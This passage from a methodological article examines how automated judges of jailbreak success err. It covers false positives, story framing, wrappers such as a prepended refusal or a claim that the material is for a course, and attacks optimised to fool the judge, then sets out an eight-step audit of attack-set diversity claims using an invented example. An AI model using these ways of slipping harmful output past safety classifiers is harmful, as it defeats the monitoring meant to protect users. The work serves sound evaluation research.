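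The same judge would have a precision of 77% if a tenth of the attacks succeeded and 97% if half did. Diversity figures are therefore least reliable for well-defended targets, where real successes are rare. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, do this calculation for judges that look for tell-tale phrases. They assume a sensitivity of 90%, a false-positive rate of 30% and a true success rate of 5%, which gives a precision of 14%. They had in mind a testing tool that had reported many successes. When they read those successes, they found that most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

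A tester who knows both error rates can correct the success rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (0.047 − 0.03)/(0.90 − 0.03), or 2%. The result is sensitive to the assumed false-positive rate. A rate of 2% instead of 3% would give 3.1%, and a rate of 4% would give 0.9%. The correction also doesn't identify which successes are real, so it can't fix a count of categories.

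### Failures that the judge hides

False negatives, where the judge marks a real success as a failure, have the opposite effect. If a judge misses a quarter of real successes at random, a category with only one success has a 25% chance of disappearing from the results, while a category with three has less than a 2% chance. Random misses therefore mostly remove rare findings, but systematic misses can remove a whole tactic, however often it worked.

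Some successful attacks are missed because of how tools record results. Noumi and colleagues found that tools often record an attack as failed when the judge couldn't evaluate the reply, for instance because a provider blocked it or it was cut short. They argue that the attack was more likely to be working in these replies than in others. They give no count to support this, but it is plausible, and counting unjudged replies separately takes almost no effort.

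### Error rates against human labels

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) compared six judges on two sets of replies that people had labelled. JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers each, did best on both sets. On 330 replies to attacks on GPT-4o mini, it had a false-positive rate of 3.9%, and its other scores imply that it missed about 8% of the successful attacks. The judge from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of attacks, gives one overall verdict. It was right on 85.5% of the same replies, but its precision was only 64.7%, so more than a third of the successes it reported were false.

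People had labelled 22% of those replies as successes. If the true success rate were 2% and JADES had the same error rates, its precision would be about 32%. That estimate may be too pessimistic, because the set leaves out refusals, which are easier to judge and make up most of the failures on a well-defended target. However, JADES had a higher false-positive rate, 5.8%, on the other set, which included refusals. The JADES developers built that second set but had no part in building the first.

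Judges of agents can check whether an action took place. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) compared two judges' verdicts with the logs, using equal numbers of marked successes and failures for each judge, and agreed with 94% and 98% of them. Every error was a failure marked as a success. Since marked successes made up half of each sample, about 12% and 4% of them were wrong.

Automated judges can also miss attacks that succeeded. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) used a panel of three judges to assess attacks on current models, and the team labelled 600 of the attempts by hand. The panel's false-positive rate was 2.3%, but it missed 23.6% of the real successes. These rates imply that the human labellers counted about 245 attempts as successes and the panel missed about 58 of them. The labellers were not experts in the subjects, and the team chose the sample partly by the panel's verdicts, so the rates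 in an ordinary run could differ.

The panel missed 33% of successful attacks in biology and 11% in cyber. If 100 attacks had worked in each area, it would have reported about 67 in biology and 89 in cyber. The target would have looked better defended in biology, and the successes less evenly spread than they were.

### Changing how a reply sounds

A judge's average error rate doesn't show what causes its errors. One way to find out is to change a reply's style without changing its content, just as testers make surface changes to attacks.

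In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite each of 100 labelled replies, half of them harmful, as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. Four safety classifiers judged every version and made the most errors on the stories. A person who relabelled the rewritten replies without seeing the classifiers' verdicts agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time.

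| Judge | Harmful replies missed: original | Missed: story | Safe replies marked harmful: original | Marked harmful: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Three of the four judges missed harm more often when it appeared in a story, while bulleted lists made little difference. The largest increase in misses was only 12 of the 50 harmful replies, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the direction matters for attack sets. When a fictional framing works on a target, the target will often answer with a story, so a judge with this weakness would undercount that tactic's successes.

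The team also deliberately added harmless text to the replies to test the judges. When the text came before and after each reply, WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original replies, missed every harmful one. HarmBench's miss rate barely changed with the same additions, but it rose to 94% when the team appended a long enough harmless passage.

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 general-purpose language models a different task, deciding which of two replies was safer. In one test, the replies were identical except for an apology at the start of one, so the correct answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version by a net 97 percentage points, and most of the other models also preferred it. The two exceptions were Command R, which preferred the version without the apology, and Command R Plus, which nearly always answered that it was a tie.

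The effect was much smaller when the replies came from different models, as in a real comparison. Adding an apology to every reply from one model then changed its share of wins by at most 15 points. The order of the replies mattered more, changing that share by up to 29 points. Longer wording made almost no difference in this test, and in the tie test most judges slightly favored the shorter wording.

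### A milder result

*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these restyling studies in which judges gave a plain verdict on one reply, and most judges' verdicts barely changed. The researchers took 600 replies from JailbreakBench, 300 harmful and 300 refusals, and added fixed passages, which they call wrappers, before or after each reply without changing the reply itself. Six wrappers made harmful replies sound responsible, and three made refusals sound dangerous.

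A judge can also change its verdict even when the reply is the same. To allow for this, the team had most of the judges score the unwrapped replies three times and recorded how often the verdicts differed, which they call the noise floor. A wrapper's effect counts only if it clearly exceeds the noise floor. For seven of the eight judges, the table gives the highest share of correct verdicts that any one wrapper reversed.

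| Judge | Noise floor | Harmful reply, verdict changed to safe | Refusal, verdict changed to unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, general instructions | 0.5% | 19.9% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, strict instructions | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.8% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3% | 12.3% | 1.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

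The eighth judge was a rule that marked any reply without a refusal phrase as unsafe. One wrapper reversed all of its correct verdicts on refusals.

Both large effects are false negatives. A brief refusal placed before the harmful text misled GPT-4o mini, and a claim that the material was for a course misled Llama Guard 4. Wrappers that added commentary but no new claim reversed far fewer verdicts, on average 2.1% of GPT-4o mini's and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. No wrapper caused many false successes among the language-model judges, although even a 2% rate would matter when counting categories.

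Taking the majority of three GPT-4o mini verdicts on each wrapped reply lowered the 19.9% only to 18.2%. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes random errors, which make a measurement unreliable, from systematic errors, which make it invalid. Averaging repeated verdicts reduces random errors but leaves systematic ones in place. Consistent verdicts are therefore no evidence that a judge is right. Llama Guard 4, for example, was wrong about the same replies nearly every time.

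Changing the instructions did much more. When GPT-4o mini had strict instructions to ignore tone and framing and look only for specific, usable harmful content, the largest effect fell from 19.9% to 1.7%. The general instructions already included a warning about replies that refuse and then comply, so that warning alone wasn't enough.

Two people checked part of the data and confirmed that 90 of 100 reversed verdicts were judge errors. The other ten were mistakes in the benchmark's labels. One checker was an author, and the other checked only 40 of the 145 items. The team wrote only nine wrappers and used small or mid-sized general models as judges, so stronger judges or other wrappers could give different results.

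### Why one study finds a coin flip

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges do only slightly better than chance on attacked models. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four open models using five attack methods and collected 6,642 human labels for the replies. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for each attack and model, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to unaltered requests and 58% of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's replies to the same requests. Accuracy also varied with the attack and the kind of harm. Changing the threshold didn't make the judges reliable, because their scores barely separated harmful replies from harmless ones.

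People labelled only replies that another judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had already marked as harmful. That excludes the plain refusals that every judge gets right and keeps the replies that judges are most likely to get wrong, so the near-chance figure describes accuracy on those harder replies. Suppose a judge scores 900 obvious refusals and 100 confusing replies. If it gets all the refusals right and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is 95% overall and 50% on the confusing replies.

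That group still matters for diversity scores because the reported successes come from it. By the paper's counts, people found 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful and 5,205 harmless, although the two percentages are swapped in the paper. The StrongREJECT judge's precision on this collection was therefore about 22%. This figure isn't typical of ordinary testing, because some of the attacks generated thousands of replies and kept whichever ones the judge flagged.

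The HarmBench classifier's measured accuracy depends heavily on which replies it judges. It agreed with people on 83% of the original replies used by Eiras and colleagues, 88% of the mixed set in Mu's comparison, which includes refusals, and around half of the preselected replies in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

An added apology or refusal affected GPT-4o mini more when it compared two replies than when it judged one. In the tie test, where both replies contained the same harm, it favoured the apologetic one by a net 76 points. When it judged single replies, adding a refusal at the start reversed about 20% of its verdicts, or under 2% with strict instructions. The two studies did not add identical passages, but the task probably explains much of the gap. The apology is the only difference between the replies in the tie test, whereas a judge of a single reply also has the harmful content to consider.

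### Juries and second opinions

If three judges each had a false-positive rate of 3% and made independent errors, a majority vote would have a false-positive rate of 0.26%. In the example with 20 unbroken categories, the expected number of false hits would fall from 15.6 to 2.5. If each judge detected 90% of real successes, the majority vote would also detect more of them, at 97%.

Automated judges share many of their errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges that were right about 51% to 59% of the time overall were right only 17% to 30% of the time on replies that all the other judges got wrong. If their errors were independent, their accuracy on these replies would have been about the same as their overall accuracy. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong, so agreement doesn't prove accuracy.

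Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had more success by choosing jurors with opposite biases. They combined Command R Plus, which was robust to most changes, with Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which tended to favour opposite positions in a pair. The three models' majority vote was much less sensitive to surface changes than typical single judges, and it beat juries of all the larger models or all the smaller ones. Apologies and the order of the replies still affected it.

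Sending only the marked successes to a second judge costs less. If the second judge has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it would remove all but about one of the 29 false successes in the earlier example and keep 16 of the 18 real ones, raising precision from 38% to 95%. But this arrangement cannot recover real successes that the first judge missed. Noumi and colleagues warn that the gain disappears if both judges fail on the same replies, and they advise using a model from a different provider or a different type of evidence. Asking one model twice with different prompts can correct a fault in the instructions, as GPT-4o mini's results show, but it is a poor substitute for an independent check.

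### When the ranking survives

A judge that gives the wrong success rate can still rank targets correctly. If its sensitivity and false-positive rate are the same on every target, and its sensitivity is the higher of the two, then targets with a higher true success rate will also have a higher reported rate, apart from chance variation.

Comparisons between targets can mislead when the judge's error rates differ from one target to another. Suppose two targets each fail 10% of the time and the judge recognises 90% of those failures, but its false-positive rate is 2% on one target and 8% on the other. The measured success rates will be 10.8% and 16.2%, and the difference comes entirely from the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues list this kind of measurement error among the reasons that comparisons of success rates often fail to support claims about which system is safer.

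In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) applied three judges to eight attack methods on three open models. Translating requests into less common languages had the highest success rate of the eight attacks under keyword matching (96.0%) and the lowest under a language-model judge using StrongREJECT's criteria (2.7%). When the team read the 50 replies selected for one target, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching was clearly at fault there, but the full set had no human labels, so the other disagreements don't show which judge was wrong.

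The ranking of the targets was much steadier than the ranking of the attacks. Averaging the published rates over the eight methods gives the following:

| Target | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 15% | 10% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74% | 18% | 23% |
| Vicuna 7B | 87% | 28% | 47% |

All three judges ranked the targets in the same order, although the rates for Vicuna range from 28% to 87%. The ranking of the attack methods probably changed between judges because the methods produce very different kinds of reply, which each judge handles differently.

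Rankings are less robust when the targets' scores are close. Zhou and colleagues found that their judges disagreed about which of four targets was safest, even on replies without wrappers. The language-model judges had rated 93% to 100% of each target's supposedly harmful replies as unsafe, which left little room to rank the targets meaningfully. When the replies were resampled, six of the seven judges kept the same target in first place only 39% to 85% of the time. The judges' errors also varied by target. The refusal wrapper reversed 39% of GPT-4o mini's correct verdicts on harmful replies from Vicuna, but only 8% on those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

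### Selecting attacks that fool the judge

All these error rates describe replies that a judge has not yet helped to select. If a tester collects K replies to a request and counts a success when the judge marks any of them, the chance of a false success is:

1 − (1 − f)ᴷ

A request counts as broken if the judge marks any reply to it as harmful. If none of the replies is really harmful, the judge's errors are independent, and its false-positive rate is 3% per reply, the chance that it wrongly marks a request as broken is 3% with one reply and 95% with 100. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the judge would mark almost every request as broken after 10,000 replies to each.

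Best-of-N, one of the methods in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request with small random changes to the characters. It was the most successful attack on one target until the team multiplied each method's success rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged replies that are real successes), which made it the least successful. This correction is somewhat harsh, because a request with several flagged replies is more likely to have at least one real success. At 22% precision and with independent errors, one flagged reply would give a 22% chance of a real success and five would give 71%. The team therefore recommends collecting several flagged replies per request, which helps only if the judge isn't making the same mistake each time.

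When an attacker learns from the judge's verdicts, each round selects further for attacks that fool the judge. In the earlier example, 62% of the reported successes were false. Suppose the attacker writes variations on all of them, and the judge marks 80% of the variations on false successes as successes, again wrongly, but only 40% of the variations on real ones. After one round, 77% of the reported successes are false, and after two rounds, 87% are. The judge's precision on the original attacks therefore no longer applies, even though the judge hasn't changed.

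Searches for variety make the judge's errors more harmful. In a grid like Rainbow Teaming's, a failed attack that the judge scores highly can occupy a cell indefinitely and keep out one that works. The experiments with mathematical solutions showed a similar problem when judges reward diversity during training.

There is less direct evidence that attackers learn to exploit success judges in this way. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human ratings of harm stayed roughly level as the attacks were optimised further, which the team interprets as a sign that the attacks may be exploiting noise in the judge. But the judges' scores didn't rise consistently either. The team also acknowledges that keeping only flagged replies made the early attacks look more harmful than they were. This would hide any later improvement.

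### When to trust a judge

Automated judges are good enough to sort large numbers of replies for human reading. They can separate plain refusals from substantive answers, and strict instructions to grade the content make them harder to mislead. They can also detect large differences in success rate between targets, if each target faces the same attacks and number of attempts and the judge's errors are similar across targets. Confirming a difference of a few points requires human labels for each target, because the judges' errors are often that large.

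Determining whether a category has been broken at all requires much lower error rates. With 50 attempts in each of 20 categories, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly mark about one category as broken. None of the studies here establishes a rate that low. To show with 95% confidence that a judge's rate is no higher than 0.1%, a tester would need to run the judge on about 3,000 attacks that people had confirmed as failures and find no false successes. Reading the reported successes in categories that have only a few usually takes far less work, and the next section covers how to choose them.

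A judge's error rate also applies only to replies like those used to measure it. A rate measured on ordinary refusals is a poor predictor of the judge's errors on stories, translations or garbled text, and a new attack method may produce any of these. Once an attacker has used the judge's verdicts to choose or improve attacks, the tester has to measure the error rate again on the resulting attacks.

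## Checking a diversity claim step by step

Anyone who wants to rely on a diversity figure has to test the score, the labels and the judge, because errors in any of them can inflate the figure. The eight steps below start with the one that takes the least work. The running example is an invented audit with invented figures.

In the audit, two teams each submit 100 attack prompts and call them diverse. Set X is 100 rewordings of one lock-picking request told as a story, many of them padded, so it has one goal and one tactic. Set Y has 10 goals, each tried with 5 tactics in 2 wordings. Its team wrote a long template for each tactic and inserted the goals, so many of its prompts share most of their text. The auditor knows none of this at the start and has only two text scores for each set. X scores as more diverse on both, with a mean Jaccard distance of 0.90 compared with 0.71 for Y, and a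 mean cosine distance of 0.34 compared with 0.31.

### Step 1: Write a claim that could turn out false

The claim that a set is "diverse" is too vague to test, so the auditor asks each team to state what varies (wording, tactic or harm category) and by how much. Both teams answer that their sets cover many goals and try each with several tactics. The auditor can then check whether the scores match the claims. Here they don't, because Jaccard distance depends only on shared words and the claims are about goals and tactics.

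The auditor should also choose the scores, comparisons and sample sizes before seeing any results. With enough encoders and subsets to choose from, an auditor could probably find a combination that favours either set. In the second study, Tava recorded the choice of two main measurements in version control before training began, and labelled the analyses added later as exploratory.

### Step 2: Remove duplicates and count what remains

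The auditor converts the prompts to one case, strips spacing and punctuation, deletes exact copies, and then searches for near-copies by embedding similarity. If the number of prompts drops a lot, the set fails. AdvBench would fail because many of its prompts are nearly identical.

Neither X nor Y contains exact copies. At the 0.95 threshold, the software flags 12 pairs in Y but none in X, because X's rewordings differ too much. The auditor reads the 12 pairs and finds that the items in each pair share a template but have different goals, so he or she keeps all 100 items in each set. Automatic deletion would have removed real variety from Y, the better set, and left X unchanged.

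The auditor should also keep the full log for any estimate of unseen clusters.

### Step 3: Run a negative control

A negative control is a set that should score low. To build one, the auditor takes one attack, writes 100 reworded and padded versions of it, matches their typical length to the real set's, and has someone confirm that they keep the same goal and tactic. If the control scores about as high as the real set, the score can't support a claim about diversity of goals or tactics. Scoring several controls built from different attacks shows how much their scores vary, which helps define "about as high".

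Five such controls score between 0.87 and 0.91 on Jaccard distance and between 0.32 and 0.35 on cosine distance. X falls inside both ranges, and Y falls below both. Neither score can therefore support either team's claim, even though Y does have ten goals.

A milder version of this check replaces part of the real set with rewordings of the rest, which should lower the score. When Wei and colleagues did this with SorryBench, scores on their coverage criteria fell by an average of 7%, while neuron coverage fell by less than 1%. Neuron coverage therefore hardly distinguished the rewordings from the prompts they replaced.

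### Step 4: Run a positive control

A score can also fail to reflect real variety. To check for this, the auditor writes 100 terse prompts in one template, each with a different known goal, like prompts A and B. This positive control should score far above the negative control.

| Set of 100 prompts (invented) | Mean Jaccard distance | Mean cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| Negative control, average of five | 0.89 | 0.33 |
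| X | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Y | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Positive control | 0.55 | 0.46 |

Jaccard distance puts the controls in the wrong order, so the auditor drops it as evidence about goals. Cosine distance orders them correctly but still scores Y below the negative control, because the long templates make Y's embeddings more similar. It detects different goals in short prompts but misses them when the goals are placed inside long templates. A second positive control, with the goals set in templates as long as those in the real set, would show this weakness directly.

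The positive control has to vary in the property the claim is about. For a claim about tactics, the positive control is one goal tried with many known tactics, and the set with 100 goals in one template becomes another negative control. Graded controls, such as the sets Wei and colleagues built with two, five and ten harm categories, are better still. A score may detect an increase from one approach to two but miss an increase from three to four, as the experiments with maths solutions showed.

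### Step 5: Match size, length and success

A set can score higher for diversity just because it is larger, has longer prompts or contains mostly failed attacks. If its lead shrinks or disappears once the compared sets match on all three, the original comparison was unfair.

In Tava's second study, comparing attackers at similar success rates reversed their diversity ranking. After 12 iterations, the attacker that learned at half speed had kept over 99% of its original spread, while the full-speed attacker against the same kind of learning target had kept 89%. But only 16% of the slower attacker's attempts succeeded, compared with 50% for the other. At points in training where each attacker succeeded 40% to 50% of the time, the slower one had kept 75% of its spread and the full-speed one 93%. These averages are rough because each covers at most four points in one training run. Still, the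 slower attacker's lead after 12 iterations seems to have come from having learned less.

In the audit, X's prompts average 60 words and Y's average 40. Comparing only pairs of similar length lowers X's Jaccard distance to 0.88 and leaves Y's at 0.71. The judge marks 40 of X's attacks and 25 of Y's as successful, so the auditor repeatedly draws 25 of X's successes at random and compares them with Y's. X still scores higher, 0.89 to 0.70, so differences in length and success rate don't explain its lead.

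### Step 6: Change the encoder and the judge

With a second encoder, the negative controls average 0.19, X scores 0.20, Y scores 0.27 and the positive control scores 0.41. Y now scores above X and clearly above the negative controls. This reversal shows that the original ranking depended on the encoder, but it doesn't show which encoder is right. The controls are better evidence for that, and they support the second encoder. The auditor should choose between encoders by the controls alone, because choosing by the result for X or Y would bring back the problem step 1 was meant to prevent.

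A held-out judge then rescores the replies and confirms 37 of X's 40 successes and 21 of Y's 25. In a real example, *AgentRedBench* (2026), a test of AI agents connected to workplace software, had GPT-5.4 rejudge 178 stored attempts because the model Haiku had both written and judged the attacks. The two models agreed 92% of the time on whether an attempt did any harm. GPT-5.4 rated as partial successes 11 attempts that Haiku had marked as failures. It also found no harm in three that Haiku had marked as harmful. Switching judges would therefore change the results more for a tester who counts partial successes than for one who counts only full successes, whose total falls from 65 to 62.

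### Step 7: Split the score by goal and tactic

This step requires labelling every prompt's goal and tactic. The labels shouldn't come from the encoder under test, or the check becomes circular. A language model can label the prompts, but it needs careful instructions. When Lee, Kim and colleagues first asked a model to group maths solutions by approach, it often separated solutions that differed only in notation or formatting. In their final instructions, they listed surface differences to ignore and told the model to merge doubtful cases and recheck every pair of groups at the end.

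An average over all pairs splits exactly into two parts:

mean distance = w × (mean within clusters) + (1 − w) × (mean between clusters)

Here a cluster is all the prompts that share both a goal and a tactic, and w is the share of pairs in which both prompts belong to the same cluster. All 4,950 pairs in X meet that condition, so its entire score of 0.90 comes from rewording. Y's pairs divide into four kinds.

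| Pairs in Y (invented) | Number | Mean Jaccard distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same goal, same tactic | 50 | 0.30 |
| Same goal, different tactic | 400 | 0.75 |
| Different goal, same tactic | 900 | 0.35 |
| Different goal, different tactic | 3,600 | 0.80 |

Only 1% of Y's pairs are rewordings, so its score of 0.71 comes almost entirely from differences between clusters. The breakdown shows that a new tactic raises the distance by 0.45 and a new goal by only 0.05. Y would still score 0.66 if it had five tactics with twenty wordings each, all for a single goal. Even for Y, the score is therefore evidence of varied tactics but almost no evidence of varied goals.

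A diversity claim fails this check if the average over pairs within clusters is high or close to the average between clusters. These averages are more informative than each part's contribution to the total, because a set with many small clusters has few pairs within them, regardless of wording.

In Tava's results, attacks for the same goal were 0.211 apart on average before training and attacks for different goals were 0.232 apart, a difference of only 10%. By the end of training against a learning target, these distances had fallen to 0.109 and 0.136. Attacks for different goals were then closer together than attacks for the same goal had been at the start, which fits Tava's conclusion that one dominant pattern had spread across the goals.

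### Step 8: Have people read a random sample

Labels from a model need a human check. Two people read the same 100 random pairs from each set, without knowing which set a pair came from, and answer whether the two prompts are the same attack. For X, both answer yes for all 100 pairs. For Y, both answer yes for 24 pairs and disagree on 12. A third person answers yes for six of those 12, which brings the total for Y to 30.

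The sample share p has a margin of error that depends on the number of pairs n. The Wilson interval works well even when p is close to 0 or 1:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

The interval runs from about 22% to 40% for 30 of 100, and from 96% to 100% for 100 of 100, so a sample of this size is easily enough to tell the two sets apart.

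But 30% looks far too high for a set with 50 combinations of goal and tactic. The question was too loose, so the readers counted a shared goal or tactic as enough. In all of Y, 27% of pairs share at least one. When the auditor asks about goal and tactic separately, 9 of the 100 pairs share a goal, 22 share a tactic, and 1 shares both. The interval for sharing both is 0.2% to 5%.

The stricter question makes it possible to convert the share for a large set into a number of equally common attacks. If 30% of random pairs had the same goal and tactic, the set would be about as varied as one with 1/0.30, or roughly three, equally common attacks. The interval would put that number between 2.5 and 4.5.

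Sampling random pairs is a poor way to find scattered repetition. Every prompt in Y has a twin with the same goal and tactic, yet only 1% of pairs are twins. The auditor should therefore also sample single prompts and have people compare each with its few nearest neighbours.

The auditor selects claimed successes differently. The auditor estimates the success rate from a random sample of them, but such a sample would come mostly from the largest categories and could miss the rare ones. To confirm which categories an attack has broken, the auditor therefore checks each category separately. If a category has only a few claimed successes, the auditor reads them all. In a larger category, the auditor reads them in random order until one proves real.

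X and Y have only 65 claimed successes between them, so people read them all.

| Result of the audit (invented) | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Jaccard distance | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Goals attempted | 1 | 10 |
| Tactics attempted | 1 | 5 |
| Goal–tactic clusters | 1 | 50 |
| Confirmed successes | 36 | 20 |
| Goals with a confirmed success | 1 | 8 |

X ranked first on the text scores, but Y is much more varied in both goals and tactics, so X's diversity claim fails. Y's team could claim diversity in what the set attempts, but not that it had broken all ten goals.

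*SynChain* (2026), which attacks agents that operate computers, shows how to check an agent judge against human readers and how easy it is to overinterpret the result. People reviewed 100 logged attempts, chosen at random within each software setting regardless of outcome, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 96, and the other four were failures that the judge had marked as successes. The paper reports a significance test with p = 0.125 as "no evidence of a systematic disagreement". But with only four disagreements, 0.125 is the lowest value that test can give, so it could not have detected a bias. The 95% interval for the disagreement rate runs from about 2% to 10%.

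### How many labels are enough

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. If the true share is around 30%, about 80 pairs give a margin of 10 percentage points, and about 320 give a margin of 5. If two people each label every pair at a minute per pair, the smaller sample takes less than three hours of their combined time and the larger nearly eleven. Extreme results need fewer labels. If each of the first 20 pairs from X contains the same attack twice, the lower end of the interval is already 84%, and there is little point in labeling more.

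If a sample of 100 cases contains no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%. In *Defense-as-Skill*, people checked a sample of the cases marked as failures and found no real successes, but the paper warns against reading this as an error rate of zero.

Labelling by a model costs much less. Lee, Kim and colleagues paid about $7 to have GPT-5.2 sort up to 9,600 solutions. It makes sense to have a model label the whole set and people check a sample of its labels. That sample can contain equal numbers of same and different pairs, as theirs roughly did, but estimating how common repetition is in the whole set requires a random sample.

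### When the readers disagree

Readers should label independently before they discuss anything, so that their agreement can be measured. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a review of 76 red-teaming papers, can't report how well its coders agreed, because one author coded each paper before the team checked it together.

Some disagreement between readers is unavoidable, and the amount varies with the subject. The readers of the maths solutions agreed on 91% of algebra pairs but only 67% of pairs in geometry and in counting and probability. GPT-5.2's overall accuracy was 85%, but the published figures imply that it matched the final labels on 62 of the 64 pairs on which the readers agreed and only 6 of the 16 disputed ones. The disputed pairs may have been hard for the model or may have had no right answer.

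Reporting a range is more honest than reporting only the settled figure. In the first reading of Y, the share of matching pairs was 24% if every disputed pair counted as different and 36% if every one counted as the same, not counting sampling error. If that range is too wide to decide the claim, the definition of "same attack" needs refining, and more labels won't help. High agreement can also be misleading when few pairs match. If 99% of pairs are different, two readers who always answer "different" will agree every time, so the auditor should also report agreement on the pairs that at least one reader called the same.

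### When the prompts are secret

Attack sets are dangerous to publish, and Tava releases only numerical summaries of its attacks. An outsider can still ask the owner to run both controls with the same software and publish the controls' scores next to the set's. The owner can also release counts by goal and tactic, average distances within and between clusters, and the share of prompts with the most common opening, since these reveal very little of the text.

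For the human check, the owner can let an approved outsider read a sample on site. The outsider should choose the sample at random after the owner has fixed the contents of the set, for instance by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the file. Otherwise the owner could pick the most varied prompts or add better ones later. If an owner offers only a single text score, readers should treat it as a claim about wording.

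### What to disclose

*What Counts as Attack Success?* finds that papers often adopt their success criteria from an earlier dataset, classifier or judge prompt without stating them. It recommends that researchers state what they count as harmful and report how they chose and validated their judge. A diversity claim requires those details and several more. The table compares the main text of *PersonaTeaming* with Tava's second study, both from 2026.

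| Item to disclose | *PersonaTeaming* | Tava |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the attacks | GPT-4o rewrites of up to 150 HarmBench prompts | A Qwen model's attacks on AdvBench goals |
| Exact score | 1 − self-BLEU, single words | Mean cosine distance within each goal, with a named encoder |
| Prompt length | Not given | Given, with an adjusted score |
| Number of duplicates removed | Not given | Not given |
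| Negative and positive controls | None | None |
| Distances within and between goals | Not given | Both given |
| Judge | GPT-4o | HarmBench classifier |
| Second judge or human check of verdicts | None | None, and listed as a limitation |
| Human labels for tactics | None | None, and automated labels described as broad |
| Access | Code public | Attacks private |

Tava discloses more of what a reader needs to interpret the score, and states which checks are missing. In *PersonaTeaming*, GPT-4o writes the attacks, judges the replies and is one of the six targets, which makes the lack of a second judge more serious. *PersonaTeaming* does recommend reporting the personas that failed to draw out harm as well as those that succeeded, and this belongs on any list of what to report. For other attack sets, it would mean listing the goals and tactics that never worked.

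*GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an attacker trained by self-play, discloses more about where its test attacks come from. It identifies the sets collected from particular training runs and warns that the generated sets are closer to the training attacks than the sets from human red-teamers are. A reader needs that information to tell whether a model has become robust to attacks in general or mostly to the kind it trained on.
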